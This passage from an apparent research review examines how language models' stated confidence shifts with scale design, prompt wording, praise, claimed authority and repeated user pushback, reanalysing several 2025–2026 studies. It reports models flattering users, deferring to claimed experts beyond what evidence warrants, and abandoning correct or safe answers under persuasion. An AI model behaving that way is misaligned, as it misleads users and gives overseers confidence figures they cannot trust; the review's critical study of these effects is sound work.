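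The 0–20 scale can convey more than the 0–100 scale even though it is coarser. Each of its steps equals five points on the 0–100 scale, so it leaves out only numbers that the models rarely used. It may also reduce the models' tendency to answer in round numbers, since 95 out of 100 becomes 19 out of 20, which is not a round number. GPT-5.2's replies to the knowledge questions were more varied on the 0–20 scale, about as varied as if the model had used seven numbers equally often, compared with three on the 0–100 scale.

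The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. Dai and Wang used cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95. Only a 10 exceeds 0.9 on the 0–10 scale, but both 19 and 20 do on the 0–20 scale, so the effective threshold for high confidence is higher on the coarser scale. Their formula for d′ also uses the confidence numbers, with another cut-off, which makes the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ hard to interpret. Meta-d′ alone gives the same best and worst scales. AUROC needs no cut-off and would be a useful check, but they report it only for the 0–100 scale.

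Calibration also looked better on the 0–20 scale, though much of that gain depends on how ECE groups the answers. With ten bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's ECE on the knowledge questions was 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With bins that each held the same number of answers, it was 0.051 and 0.048. The same change in bins shrank Llama 4 Maverick's gap between the two scales from 0.033 to 0.003.

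Changed answers probably don't explain the pattern, because each model's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across the five scales that start at zero. The answers were not held fixed, though, and accuracy can stay level while some answers improve and others get worse. Not every finding about confidence depends on the scale. Kim and Kang obtained their main result, about how the surrounding text affects token scores, on both a 0.0 to 1.0 scale and a 0 to 100 scale.

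### When the scale starts above zero

The ranges that start at 20, 40 or 60 test whether a model takes any notice of the lower limit. To compare them, Dai and Wang converted each reply c on a scale from l to u:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{c - l}{u - l}$$

The midpoint of a scale from 60 to 100 is 80, because (80 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.5. A model that follows the instruction should write 80 where it would have written 50 on the usual scale, and 98 where it would have written 95.

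The models did not use the range that way. On the usual scale, the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's replies covered 12.4 points. On the new scale, they covered 7.2% of the range, or just under 3 points. They would have covered 12.4% of it, or about 5 points, if the model had rescaled its confidence properly, and 31% if it had ignored the new lower limit and written the same numbers as before. Qwen3-30B's replies covered only 3.1% of the range, or just over 1 point.

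All six models thus bunched their replies even more tightly near the top. The numbers were then much less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones, as the last column of the table shows, and GPT-5.2's ECE doubled from 0.08 to 0.16. A lower limit of 20 made little difference, and a lower limit of 40 had an intermediate effect.

This makes stated confidence hard to compare across scales. A 90 on a 60–100 scale means 90% if the model ignored the lower limit and 75% if the model followed it, but these results fit neither assumption.

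Dai and Wang also tried ranges with unusual limits, such as 0–73 and 14–86, to see whether the models would still favour round numbers. Between 69% and 83% of the replies were still multiples of five. On a scale of 3 to 38, multiples of five made up 58% to 68% of the replies, although they are only seven of the 36 permitted numbers. The models also broke the rules more often on that scale, with 9% to 21% of replies clearly outside the range. Lowering the top of the usual scale from 100 to 97 reduced the ratio by 0.02 for every model. Dai and Wang take this as a sign that 100 is an especially strong anchor, though the effect is small.

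### Scores in the worked examples

A worked example shows the model what a reply should look like, and if the example includes a confidence score, the model may imitate the score too. Zhang and colleagues searched systematically for the example scores that worked best. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, on three of their classification tasks. One task was to pick the humorous misspelling of a film or band name.

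The prompts for base models contained two solved questions, each with a score out of ten, and the researchers tried different pairs of scores. The prompts for instruction-tuned models contained a single example score in the format instructions. The researchers tried every value from 1 to 10 for this score, tried a random value, and also tried leaving the score out.

When both examples had the same score, the models' own scores varied less and correlated less with token confidence. A very high example score raised the models' scores, often to between 8 and 10, and made them vary less. Example scores that were close but not equal generally gave the best accuracy and the strongest correlation with token confidence. Zhang and colleagues chose example scores of 5 and 6 for one base-model prompt, 4 and 5 for the other, and 2 for the instruction-tuned models.

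The search does not show how much an example score changes the model's stated confidence when its answer stays the same. The example scores also affected accuracy, so some answers must have changed too. Zhang and colleagues used the results to choose the prompts for their comparison across 30 models, so on three of the eight classification tasks the prompts are already biased towards a link between stated and token confidence. For tasks with free-form answers, they gave the examples random scores instead. This avoids favouring one number but can give a score of 0 or 1 to an answer that the prompt presents as correct.

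### Words instead of numbers

Some prompts ask for a phrase, such as "moderately confident", instead of a number. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared how well the two formats worked for weighting votes. They sampled 16 replies per question from GPT-4.1-nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, on all eight classification tasks, and chose the answer with the most votes. In one version, the model labelled each answer "very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain", which counted as three, two or one votes. In another, it gave each answer a score from 0 to 10, which was used as the number of votes.

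Accuracy was 73.1% with one vote per reply and no confidence question, 75.3% with verbal labels and 78.3% with numerical scores. The scores also varied much more than the labels. But the two formats differed in how many levels they offered and how much weight they could give a reply, so these results don't show that numbers are better than words as such. A "very confident" reply counted at most three times as much as an "uncertain" one, whereas a score of 9 counted nine times as much as a score of 1, and a score of 0 removed the reply. A fairer test would use the same number of levels in both formats.

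*Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes a check that replaced ratings from 1 to 10 with a scale of ten phrases to see whether a model's self-assessments stayed consistent. Its main experiments used numerical ratings because Tian and colleagues had found them better calibrated.

### Rewording the question

Chen, Tang and Chen (2025) report in *Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs* that small changes in phrasing significantly altered a model's stated confidence even when its prediction stayed the same. Their example replaces a plain question about how confident the model is with a request to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news stories by topic and answering yes-or-no questions.

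The published figures support a weaker claim. They give ECE and AUROC for a prompt with no prefix and for three prompts with an added opening sentence, such as a request to verify the relevant information carefully before responding. These sentences ask the model to answer carefully but don't change the confidence question. On film reviews, the request to verify information lowered Llama's ECE from 0.126 to 0.073 but raised Mistral's from 0.154 to 0.167. Across all three tasks, the added sentences lowered Llama's ECE in all nine comparisons and raised Mistral's in five of nine.

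In these tests, the model made up to 20 guesses per text and gave each a confidence level from "lowest" to "highest". The researchers combined the guesses and levels into one score, so this score was not a single stated number either. A sentence that changed the mix of guesses could therefore change the score even if the model's final prediction was unchanged. Chen and colleagues do not report how much the score shifted when the prediction stayed the same, so their study provides evidence that wording affects calibration but does not measure steering.

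Newer closed models looked steadier in *Look It Up* (Kale, 2026), a study of how models use web search. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered 100 factual questions with the confidence question worded two ways. One wording asked the model to rate its confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other asked it to accompany the answer with a confidence score in the same range. Without web search, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude. With web search, it was 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.86 for Claude. Kale concludes that the scores are reasonably stable.

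However, two wordings can produce highly correlated scores even if one consistently produces higher scores. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so adding the same amount to every number in one set does not change it. If one wording produces scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and another produces 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for the same questions, the correlation is 1 even though every score is 0.1 higher. Kale reports only the correlations, not the average score under each wording, so the check cannot rule out this kind of steering.

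A correlation of 0.85 also leaves room for sizeable differences on single questions. Suppose that both sets of scores have the same mean and the same standard deviation s. The standard deviation of the difference between the two scores for a question is then

$$s\sqrt{2(1 - r)}$$

With s = 0.2 and r = 0.85, this comes to 0.11. A difference that large could easily move an answer across a cut-off such as 0.8. Some of it may be ordinary variation between runs, which Kale did not measure separately. The two wordings were also very similar, so this is a mild test.

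Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, used a measure that detects shifts in the level of confidence. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 families, ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For each question, they kept only the prompts whose answers GPT-4o judged equivalent to the default prompt's answer, so the comparison comes close to holding the answer fixed. They then took the standard deviation of the confidence scores across those prompts. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average of these standard deviations.

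Stated confidence had a robustness of 0.99 on science questions and 0.98 on questions about less well-known subjects, so it typically varied by only one or two percentage points. A score based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens was less steady, with a robustness of 0.94 and 0.95. All these robustness figures are slightly too high, because a question counts as perfectly robust if no other prompt produced an equivalent answer. The ten prompt versions changed only the request for an answer, so the figures don't measure how much stated confidence would vary if the confidence question were reworded.

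Stated confidence may be robust partly because it depends so little on the answer. Xia and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question and checked whether confidence changed when the meaning of the answer did. On the science questions, stated confidence differed by only about 0.03 more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. To illustrate the problem, they simulated a score that reflects only how hard a question is. It was almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.83, even though it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence.

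## Experiments with praise, criticism and claimed authority

A model's stated confidence can also change when the prompt includes praise or criticism of the model, or an endorsement of an answer. Calling a model a genius provides almost no evidence about whether its next answer is right, but an expert's opinion of that answer may be good evidence. A model that becomes more confident after reading the expert's opinion may therefore be reasoning well.

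### Praise, insults and irrelevant remarks

Zhang and colleagues tested three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B, on all eight of their classification tasks with short cues at the start of the prompt. They wrote three approving, three critical and three irrelevant cues, and averaged the results within each kind. One approving cue was "Your last answer was perfect." A critical one told the model that it knew nothing about logic, reasoning, maths or grammar, and an irrelevant one claimed that square circles can run faster than triangles. In a separate test, the researchers told the model to make sure its stated confidence reflected the softmax probabilities from its final layer, which are used to calculate its token confidence.

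The table compares each version with the original prompt. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the added text had no effect.

| Added text | Mean stated confidence (0–10) | p | Correlation with token confidence | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | | 0.27 | |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.028 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.024 |
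| Irrelevant remarks | 8.65 | 0.021 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| Instruction to report softmax probabilities | 8.40 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Every kind of cue raised stated confidence, even the insults. Approval raised it most, by 0.38 points out of 10, but irrelevant remarks raised it by 0.23. The 0.15-point difference might be due to the praise itself, but Zhang and colleagues do not report whether it is significant. Criticism raised confidence slightly less than irrelevant remarks did. Much of the increase may therefore come from having extra text at the start of these prompts, regardless of what it says.

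The table also contains eight significance tests, which makes a chance finding more likely. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.00625. Three results remain significant at that level: the rise in confidence after approval, and the falls in correlation after criticism and after irrelevant remarks.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that tone inflates stated confidence without tying it more closely to the model's probabilities. But they do not report accuracy or mean token confidence under each cue, and both could have changed because the cues came before the question. If approval also raised token confidence by about four percentage points, the confidence divergence would be zero. If approval changed some of the answers, part of the 0.38 points would come from comparing confidence in different answers.

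The fall in correlation is hard to interpret too, because scores near the top of a scale have little room to rise. Suppose four answers have token confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the model states 7, 8, 9 and 10. The correlation is 1. If a cue raises each score by two points, up to a maximum of 10, the model states 9, 10, 10 and 10, and the correlation drops to 0.77 even though token confidence has not changed. The researchers had also partly tuned the original prompt for a strong correlation, so almost any change to the prompt was likely to weaken it.

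The instruction to report softmax probabilities did not significantly change mean stated confidence or the correlation. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.28 to +0.21 points for its effect on mean stated confidence, which is wide enough to include a shift as large as the one after criticism. The interval for its effect on the correlation is about −0.11 to +0.03, so the instruction brought stated confidence at most slightly closer to token confidence.

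The model names match the base versions, which are not trained to treat text as a message addressed to them. The models had also given no earlier answer for "Your last answer was perfect" to refer to. A chat model that has just answered a question might respond differently to praise.

### How much an endorsement should change confidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of a justified shift. Suppose a question has four options and a model gives its answer a probability of 0.6. An expert who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, endorses the same answer. The expert would do this with probability 0.9 if the answer is right and 0.1 / 3, or about 0.033, if it is wrong. The model's confidence should then be

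$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.033} \approx 0.98$$

The evidence here warrants a rise from 0.6 to 0.98, though a rise that large would look dramatic in a steering experiment. The next table repeats the calculation for less reliable advisers and for advisers who disagree, assuming that the model splits its remaining 0.4 evenly among the other options.

| How often the adviser is right | Warranted confidence if the adviser agrees | Warranted confidence if the adviser picks another option |
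|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.13 |

If the adviser is right 50% of the time, the model's original answer is still the most likely one after a disagreement, but if the adviser is right 70% of the time, the adviser's option becomes more likely and the model should change its answer.

These figures depend on details that prompts rarely include. If the model's answer is a tempting one that the expert always picks when wrong, the expert's agreement warrants a confidence of 0.93 instead of 0.98. If half of such endorsements are fake and name an option at random, the warranted confidence is 0.86.

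Praise of the model has no comparable effect. A user who calls the model a genius would probably do so whether or not its next answer is right, so confidence should stay at 0.6. Even if such praise were 10% more likely before a right answer than before a wrong one, confidence should rise only to 0.62. A compliment on earlier answers is slightly better evidence if the user has checked them, because it suggests the model is good at this kind of question.

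*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) applies the same standard to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. It describes factual sycophancy as updating towards a user's belief more than the evidence justifies. It uses Bayes' rule only to judge whether an update is warranted, because the probabilities are usually unknown in ordinary conversation and models often depart from the rule.

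### Students, professors and physicians

Most experiments on claimed authority have measured answers or token probabilities, not stated confidence. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 open models of up to 32 billion parameters on algebra problems, law exam questions and two sets of medical exam questions. They ran each question once alone, four times with a line endorsing the right answer and four times with a line endorsing a wrong one. In each line, they stated only what kind of person favored which answer. For the medical questions, that person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician.

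Endorsements generally had more influence as the endorser's rank rose. The researchers' main example is DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model that got 54.3% of one medical set right without an endorsement. These are its results on that set:

| Endorser | Change in accuracy, right answer endorsed (points) | Change in accuracy, wrong answer endorsed (points) | Answers unchanged when a wrong answer was endorsed |
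|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 | 80.0% |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 | 79.7% |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 | 75.8% |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 | 38.6% |

Mammen and colleagues treat this as a bias that overrides the model's own reasoning, but deferring to the physician could still improve the model's overall accuracy. The model got 92.4% of the questions right when the physician endorsed the right answer and 18.7% when the physician endorsed a wrong one. Deferring would therefore help if physicians were right more than about 48% of the time, which is a low threshold for a medical exam.

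The same argument can't justify the model's response to a first-year student's endorsement. The endorsement lowered accuracy whether the student was right or wrong, but more when the student was right, as would happen if the model tended to pick answers other than the student's.

The researchers measured confidence by the entropy of the option probabilities, which is low when one option has most of the probability. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, this model's entropy fell by 0.26, which they describe as increased confidence in wrong answers. But 61% of its answers had changed. Entropy does not show which option the model favours, so a fall can mean that the model has switched to another answer and is surer of it than it was of the first. The researchers did not ask any model to state its confidence.

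Some baselines were also weak. Three models got only 26% to 28% of the same medical questions right without an endorsement, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen-2.5-14B got 52.3% right, and a first-year student's endorsement of a wrong answer raised its accuracy by 18 points. Deference to the student would have lowered accuracy, so the extra line must have changed something else about how the model answered. A line that endorsed nothing would have been a useful control.

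Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are susceptible despite their long chains of thought. However, they measured the probabilities of the answer letters without having the models write out their reasoning, so the experiment does not test whether reasoning makes the models less susceptible.

They also looked for a representation of expertise inside the models. At each layer, a model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers had models process correct answers written in the style of a professor or a high-school student, without naming either, and called the difference between the average activations for the two styles an expertise direction. When a physician had endorsed a wrong answer to a medical question, subtracting this direction from the activations while a model answered brought accuracy back towards the baseline. Adding it made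 endorsements from low-ranking people more persuasive. This suggests that a scholarly style and a professional title affect the answer partly through the same internal features. The two styles also differed in technical vocabulary and in how sure they sounded, so the direction may not represent expertise alone.

### Friends, experts and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, compared answers attributed to experts with answers attributed to friends and other language models. They tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets, which covered reading comprehension, general reasoning and moral judgment. The prompt told the model that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or language models had all given the same answer. For each source, that answer was right half the time.

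When nine experts gave the wrong answer, the tested models followed it 37% of the time on reading comprehension, 39% on reasoning and 64% on moral judgment. When the same wrong answer came from nine language models, the tested models followed it 16%, 16% and 39% of the time. Friends had about as much influence as language models. These figures include questions on which a model would have given the wrong answer anyway, but those questions don't explain the gap between sources, since every source was tested on the same questions.

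In a second experiment, one human and one language model disagreed. The models seldom changed their original answers. When the human was an expert, for example, they changed their answers on 7% of the reading questions. When they did change an answer, they moved towards the expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the question set. When the human was a friend instead, they moved towards the friend only 28% to 40% of the time.

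Bajaj and Tiganj did not collect stated confidence either, but they recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for Llama 3.3 70B on the reading questions. They expressed these as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. When nine sources gave the wrong answer, the log-odds moved towards it by an average of 7.97 for experts, 3.70 for language models and 2.31 for friends.

The size of a justified shift depends on how reliable the sources are and whether they reached their answers independently. Nine independent experts who are each right 90% of the time would justify a shift of 9 × ln 9, or about 19.8, so 7.97 looks cautious. If each were right 71% of the time, they would justify a shift of 7.97. If all nine had relied on one textbook, their agreement would count as a single endorsement, and a shift of 7.97 would be justified only if that textbook were right more than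 99.9% of the time. The prompt did not specify whether the experts had reached their answers independently.

The experts in this experiment were no more accurate than chance, but the model could not have inferred that from a single question. Its agreement with them therefore shows that the label influenced its answer, but doesn't show that it gave the label too much weight.

Claims of authority still affect the answers of newer models. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested five open models and three closed ones (GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Gemini-3.1-Pro) on trivia. A note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers in every model except Gemini-3.1-Pro. In most of the models, the note had a larger effect than a user who claimed to be a domain expert and gave the same answer.

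Kumar and Chopra also found separate internal directions for the two cues. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the wrong source by 70 percentage points and agreement with the wrong user by 17. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with the wrong source by 11 points and agreement with the wrong user by 42. Training a model not to give in to users may therefore leave it just as likely to give in to a document labelled as verified. These experiments also measured answers, not stated confidence.

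### When the answer is the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, did measure stated confidence, and they held the answer fixed. They took multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and presented each of the four options in turn as the answer, either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. They then asked how likely the answer was to be correct, as a percentage or as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They also recorded the probability of the token "True". These are the increases in confidence, in percentage points, when the answer appeared as the model's own:

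| Model | Percentage | Phrase | Probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5 | 41.6 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 35.4 | 46.1 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.1 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.1 | 19.8 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.2 | 22.2 | 7.6 |

All the differences are in the same direction, though they range from negligible to very large. Averaged across the six open models, the pattern also held for school mathematics, common misconceptions and questions without listed options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call it an ownership bias. They point out that sycophancy, a tendency to please the user, would have the opposite effect and raise the model's confidence in the user's answer.

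However, the user in these prompts claimed no expertise and expressed no opinion. The message only introduced "a multiple-choice question (with answer)". The result therefore does not show how a model would rate an answer from a user who said they were a professor.

The two versions differed in wording as well as attribution. The researchers asked for a percentage for "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, and they also changed the opening instruction. Changing only the speaker would show how much of the gap comes from ownership.

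Part of the gap could be justified if a model's own answers are usually better than those it receives from users. But having produced an answer is not independent evidence for it. If the model chose B because it thought B had a 60% chance of being right, becoming more confident after seeing B in its own turn would count the same evidence twice.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's, because this usually improved calibration. However, they asked about every option, which favours this recommendation. One option in four is right, so average accuracy is 25%, but average confidence in an option was between about 50% and 79% when it was presented as the model's own answer. Almost anything that lowers confidence from that level will reduce ECE. The gain may be smaller for the answers a model actually chooses, which are right much more often.

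### Telling deference from steering

A model that shifts its stated confidence more for a professor than for a student isn't necessarily being steered, because it is reasonable to defer more to someone who is likely to know more than you do. If the prompt states how accurate the adviser is, the warranted shift can be calculated and compared with the actual shift.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, two possible latitudes for a city. After it chose one, they told it what another language model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. They measured Gemma's confidence from its token probabilities, adjusted to match accuracy, and compared the change in confidence with the change Bayes' rule would give.

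When the model could not see its first answer, agreement from the adviser moved its confidence by about 1.1 times the warranted amount, and disagreement moved it by about 2.6 times. Opposing advice had an effect even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, which is no better than guessing between two options and warrants no shift. At that accuracy, the model switched answers more than half the time if its initial confidence was below about 0.77. Some of those switches would have happened without advice, because the researchers sampled the replies, but the overall results for disagreement suggest that the model deferred more than was reasonable. When people push back on an answer the model can still see, including by claiming authority, the continuing conversation also affects its response.

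A test also has to separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the claim. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to reconsider an answer after reading six lines that asserted a wrong one. With no speaker named, the lines overturned 66.5% of correct answers. Attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised that to 79.4%. Asking the models to check their answers overturned 10.3%, and six neutral reminders overturned 19.7%. Without the no-speaker version, a researcher might have attributed nearly all of the effect to the experts, when naming them added only about 13 percentage points.

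With two of the models, Hu and Qu also varied a short phrase describing where the lines came from. The lines overturned 98.7% of correct answers when they were described as coming from an expert, 91.5% when described as coming from a person and 52.0% when described as an unrelated random string. The stated source therefore made some difference, but text with no evidential value still changed about half of the correct answers.

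*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested the effects of status and confident phrasing separately, using a note that recommended a wrong answer to one model. Attributing the note to a session organiser or a professor instead of another participant raised the error rate by about 10 percentage points, and phrasing it assertively instead of hesitantly raised it by 16. When the note included a false explanation, the two effects grew to about 25 and 27 points. The organiser and the professor had similar effects, although a professor of the subject should know more about the answer.

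Sounding certain does not always change a model's behaviour much. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026), changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" shifted a Qwen model's behaviour by only about 0.01 on a task about colours.

*BASIL* (2025) comes closer to testing stated confidence. It asks a model for its beliefs when the prompt contains no opinion, when an unnamed outsider predicts an outcome, and when the user makes the same prediction. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the prediction coming from the user. The paper then checks whether each opinion moves the model's stated beliefs toward or away from the Bayesian answer.

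In an experiment on steering, it would be most useful to endorse the answer the model has already given. Endorsing a different answer often changes the model's choice, as it did for most of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B's answers when a physician endorsed a wrong option. That leaves few questions on which to compare the model's confidence in the same answer. A supporting endorsement usually leaves the answer unchanged. The researcher could state the endorser's accuracy, vary it from chance upwards, and select questions on which the model starts well below full confidence. If support from an endorser with chance accuracy raised confidence more than an irrelevant remark of the same length did, the extra rise would be steering.

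## Conversation experiments with persuasion and pushback

In a conversation, a user can repeatedly object to the model's answer. After each objection, the model can keep both its answer and its stated confidence, keep its answer but change its confidence, or change its answer. Most studies count only changed answers, so they miss changes in confidence when the answer stays the same.

Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, ran an early test on three models from 2024. They asked each model questions about cause and effect and then told it, "Please think again carefully". GPT-4o changed 17% of its answers, GPT-4-turbo changed 61%, and Mistral Large 2 changed 87%. On a set of logic problems, GPT-4-turbo stated 100% confidence in every answer, yet in separate sessions it changed 88% of its answers when told to think again.

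In another version, the researchers asked for a confidence score first and then explained that they always ask models to double-check. GPT-4o and Mistral then changed only 2% of their answers, so this version comes close to isolating changes in stated confidence. The share of GPT-4o's scores at 95 or above rose from 40% to 66%, and changed answers can explain only about two of those 26 points. Mistral's share fell from 86% to 78%. The request contained no evidence, yet stated confidence rose in one model and fell in the other, although asking for a score twice may also have had an effect.

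### How often three turns of argument flip an answer

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test called DuET-PD. It gave nine models 650 multiple-choice questions on professional knowledge and 472 on safety. In each safety question, one option was the safe response to a risky request. After the model's first answer, three successive messages argued for a wrong option if the answer was right, or for the right option if it was wrong.

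The researchers ran each conversation in seven versions. One only repeated that the correct answer was "actually" the target option. The others added evidence, logic, an expert's endorsement, an institution's endorsement, or an appeal to positive or negative emotion. After each message, the researchers asked the original question again and left that check out of the conversation history. These are the percentages of first answers that had changed after three messages, averaged over the seven versions:

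| Model | Knowledge: right answers lost | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers lost | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1 | 85.3 | 12.5 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 96.4 | 24.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.2 | 98.3 | 80.6 | 90.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7 | 97.6 | 75.1 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.8 | 85.0 | 44.1 | 32.8 |
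| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 83.1 | 94.5 | 66.5 | 47.8 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 73.3 | 88.0 | 45.6 | 28.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.8 | 95.2 | 26.6 | 61.1 |

Tan and colleagues stress that GPT-4o's accuracy on the knowledge questions fell to 27.3% under misleading persuasion. That figure covers all the questions, including the 44% the model got wrong at the start. The model kept about half of its initially correct answers.

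Adding arguments was little more effective than just repeating the wrong answer. Repetition overturned 76% of the open models' right answers, and none of the six versions that elaborated on the wrong answer did better. For the two GPT models, repetition overturned 32%, and adding evidence, the most effective elaboration, raised that to 41%. Much of that evidence was invented, but the models could not check it.

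The study measures token confidence over the option letters, not stated confidence. It plots average confidence in the right answer and in the targeted wrong answer for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Confidence shifted most after the first message and less after later ones. GPT-4o resisted persuasion better on safety questions than on knowledge questions.

These curves cannot isolate the second outcome, because they average over answers that flipped and answers that held. But a published sample dialogue shows token confidence changing while the answer stays the same. Llama-3.1-8B switched to an unsafe option after the first message, with 0.81 confidence. Two more messages raised its confidence in that option to 0.91 and then 0.98.

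### Confidence that moves while the answer holds

The best evidence on the second outcome comes from Huang, Kwak and An's *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026). The study used 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech, all of which GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% token confidence. Six models then received up to four messages arguing against a correct answer. In one version, the model gave a confidence score from 0 to 5 with every answer.

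Huang and colleagues grouped the conversations by the turn at which the answer flipped. The next table compares answers that flipped after the second message with answers that never flipped. Every score is for the original answer, so each row compares scores for the same answer.

| Model | Flipped at turn 2: start | Flipped at turn 2: after first message | Never flipped: start | Never flipped: after first message | Never flipped: final check |
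|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.11 | 3.74 | 4.56 | 4.52 | 4.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.50 | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.66 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.06 | 3.13 | 3.96 | 3.01 | 3.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.86 | 4.59 | 4.91 | 4.55 | 4.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.99 | 4.20 | 2.85 | 3.16 | 3.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.39 | 4.14 | 4.63 | 4.72 | 4.64 |

The researchers conclude that confidence falls before a belief flips and could serve as an early warning. This holds for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B, whose confidence scores fell before an answer flipped but fell little or not at all on answers that never flipped. In the GPT-4o-mini conversations where the answer flipped only at the fourth message, the score fell from 4.34 to 3.90 before the flip. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B lost at least as much confidence in answers that never flipped, so a fall did not predict a flip. In the other two models, confidence rose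 whether or not the answer later flipped.

Some of the apparent decay also comes from the flip itself. For Qwen 2.5 72B's latest flips, the score dropped from 4.41 to 3.60 at the fourth message, but the 3.60 is the score for the new answer.

Stated confidence can therefore change considerably while the answer stays the same. The largest shift, 0.95 points, is almost a fifth of the scale. It isn't clear how much of this shift counts as steering, because the messages contained apparent evidence that could justify some loss of confidence. There was also no comparison conversation with neutral user messages.

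For comparison, Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, included conversations in which the user only asked the model to answer again or agreed with it. The answers almost never changed, but Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence still fell as the conversation went on. Tran attributes this drop to the number of turns, not to evidence, and found it mostly in that model. The averages include the few answers that did change, so they are close to the averages for unchanged answers but not exactly the same.

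The result also conflicts with the table above, where the same Qwen model became more confident under pressure. Tran used short-answer questions, while Huang and colleagues used yes-or-no questions and a different scale, and either difference could matter.

The clearest effect on token confidence appears without any argument. When Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma 3 12B its own first answer and replaced the adviser's answer with "xx", the model never changed its answer, and its confidence in that answer was higher than when they hid it. Across all their conditions, showing the first answer reduced how often the model changed its answer from 32.5% to 13.1%. A model that can see its earlier answer is thus less likely to change it, which matters for any experiment that keeps the first answer in the conversation.

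Stated confidence can also stay the same when the answer flips. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), vision-language models, which take images as well as text, faced repeated assertions of a wrong answer. Many gave up correct answers, but no model's mean stated confidence moved by more than 0.079 on a scale of 0 to 1 in any condition. A user who looked only at the number would not notice that the answer had changed. However, these means combine held and flipped answers, so they don't show confidence in flipped answers separately, and rises on some questions may cancel falls on others.

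### Low starting confidence and the effect of asking for it

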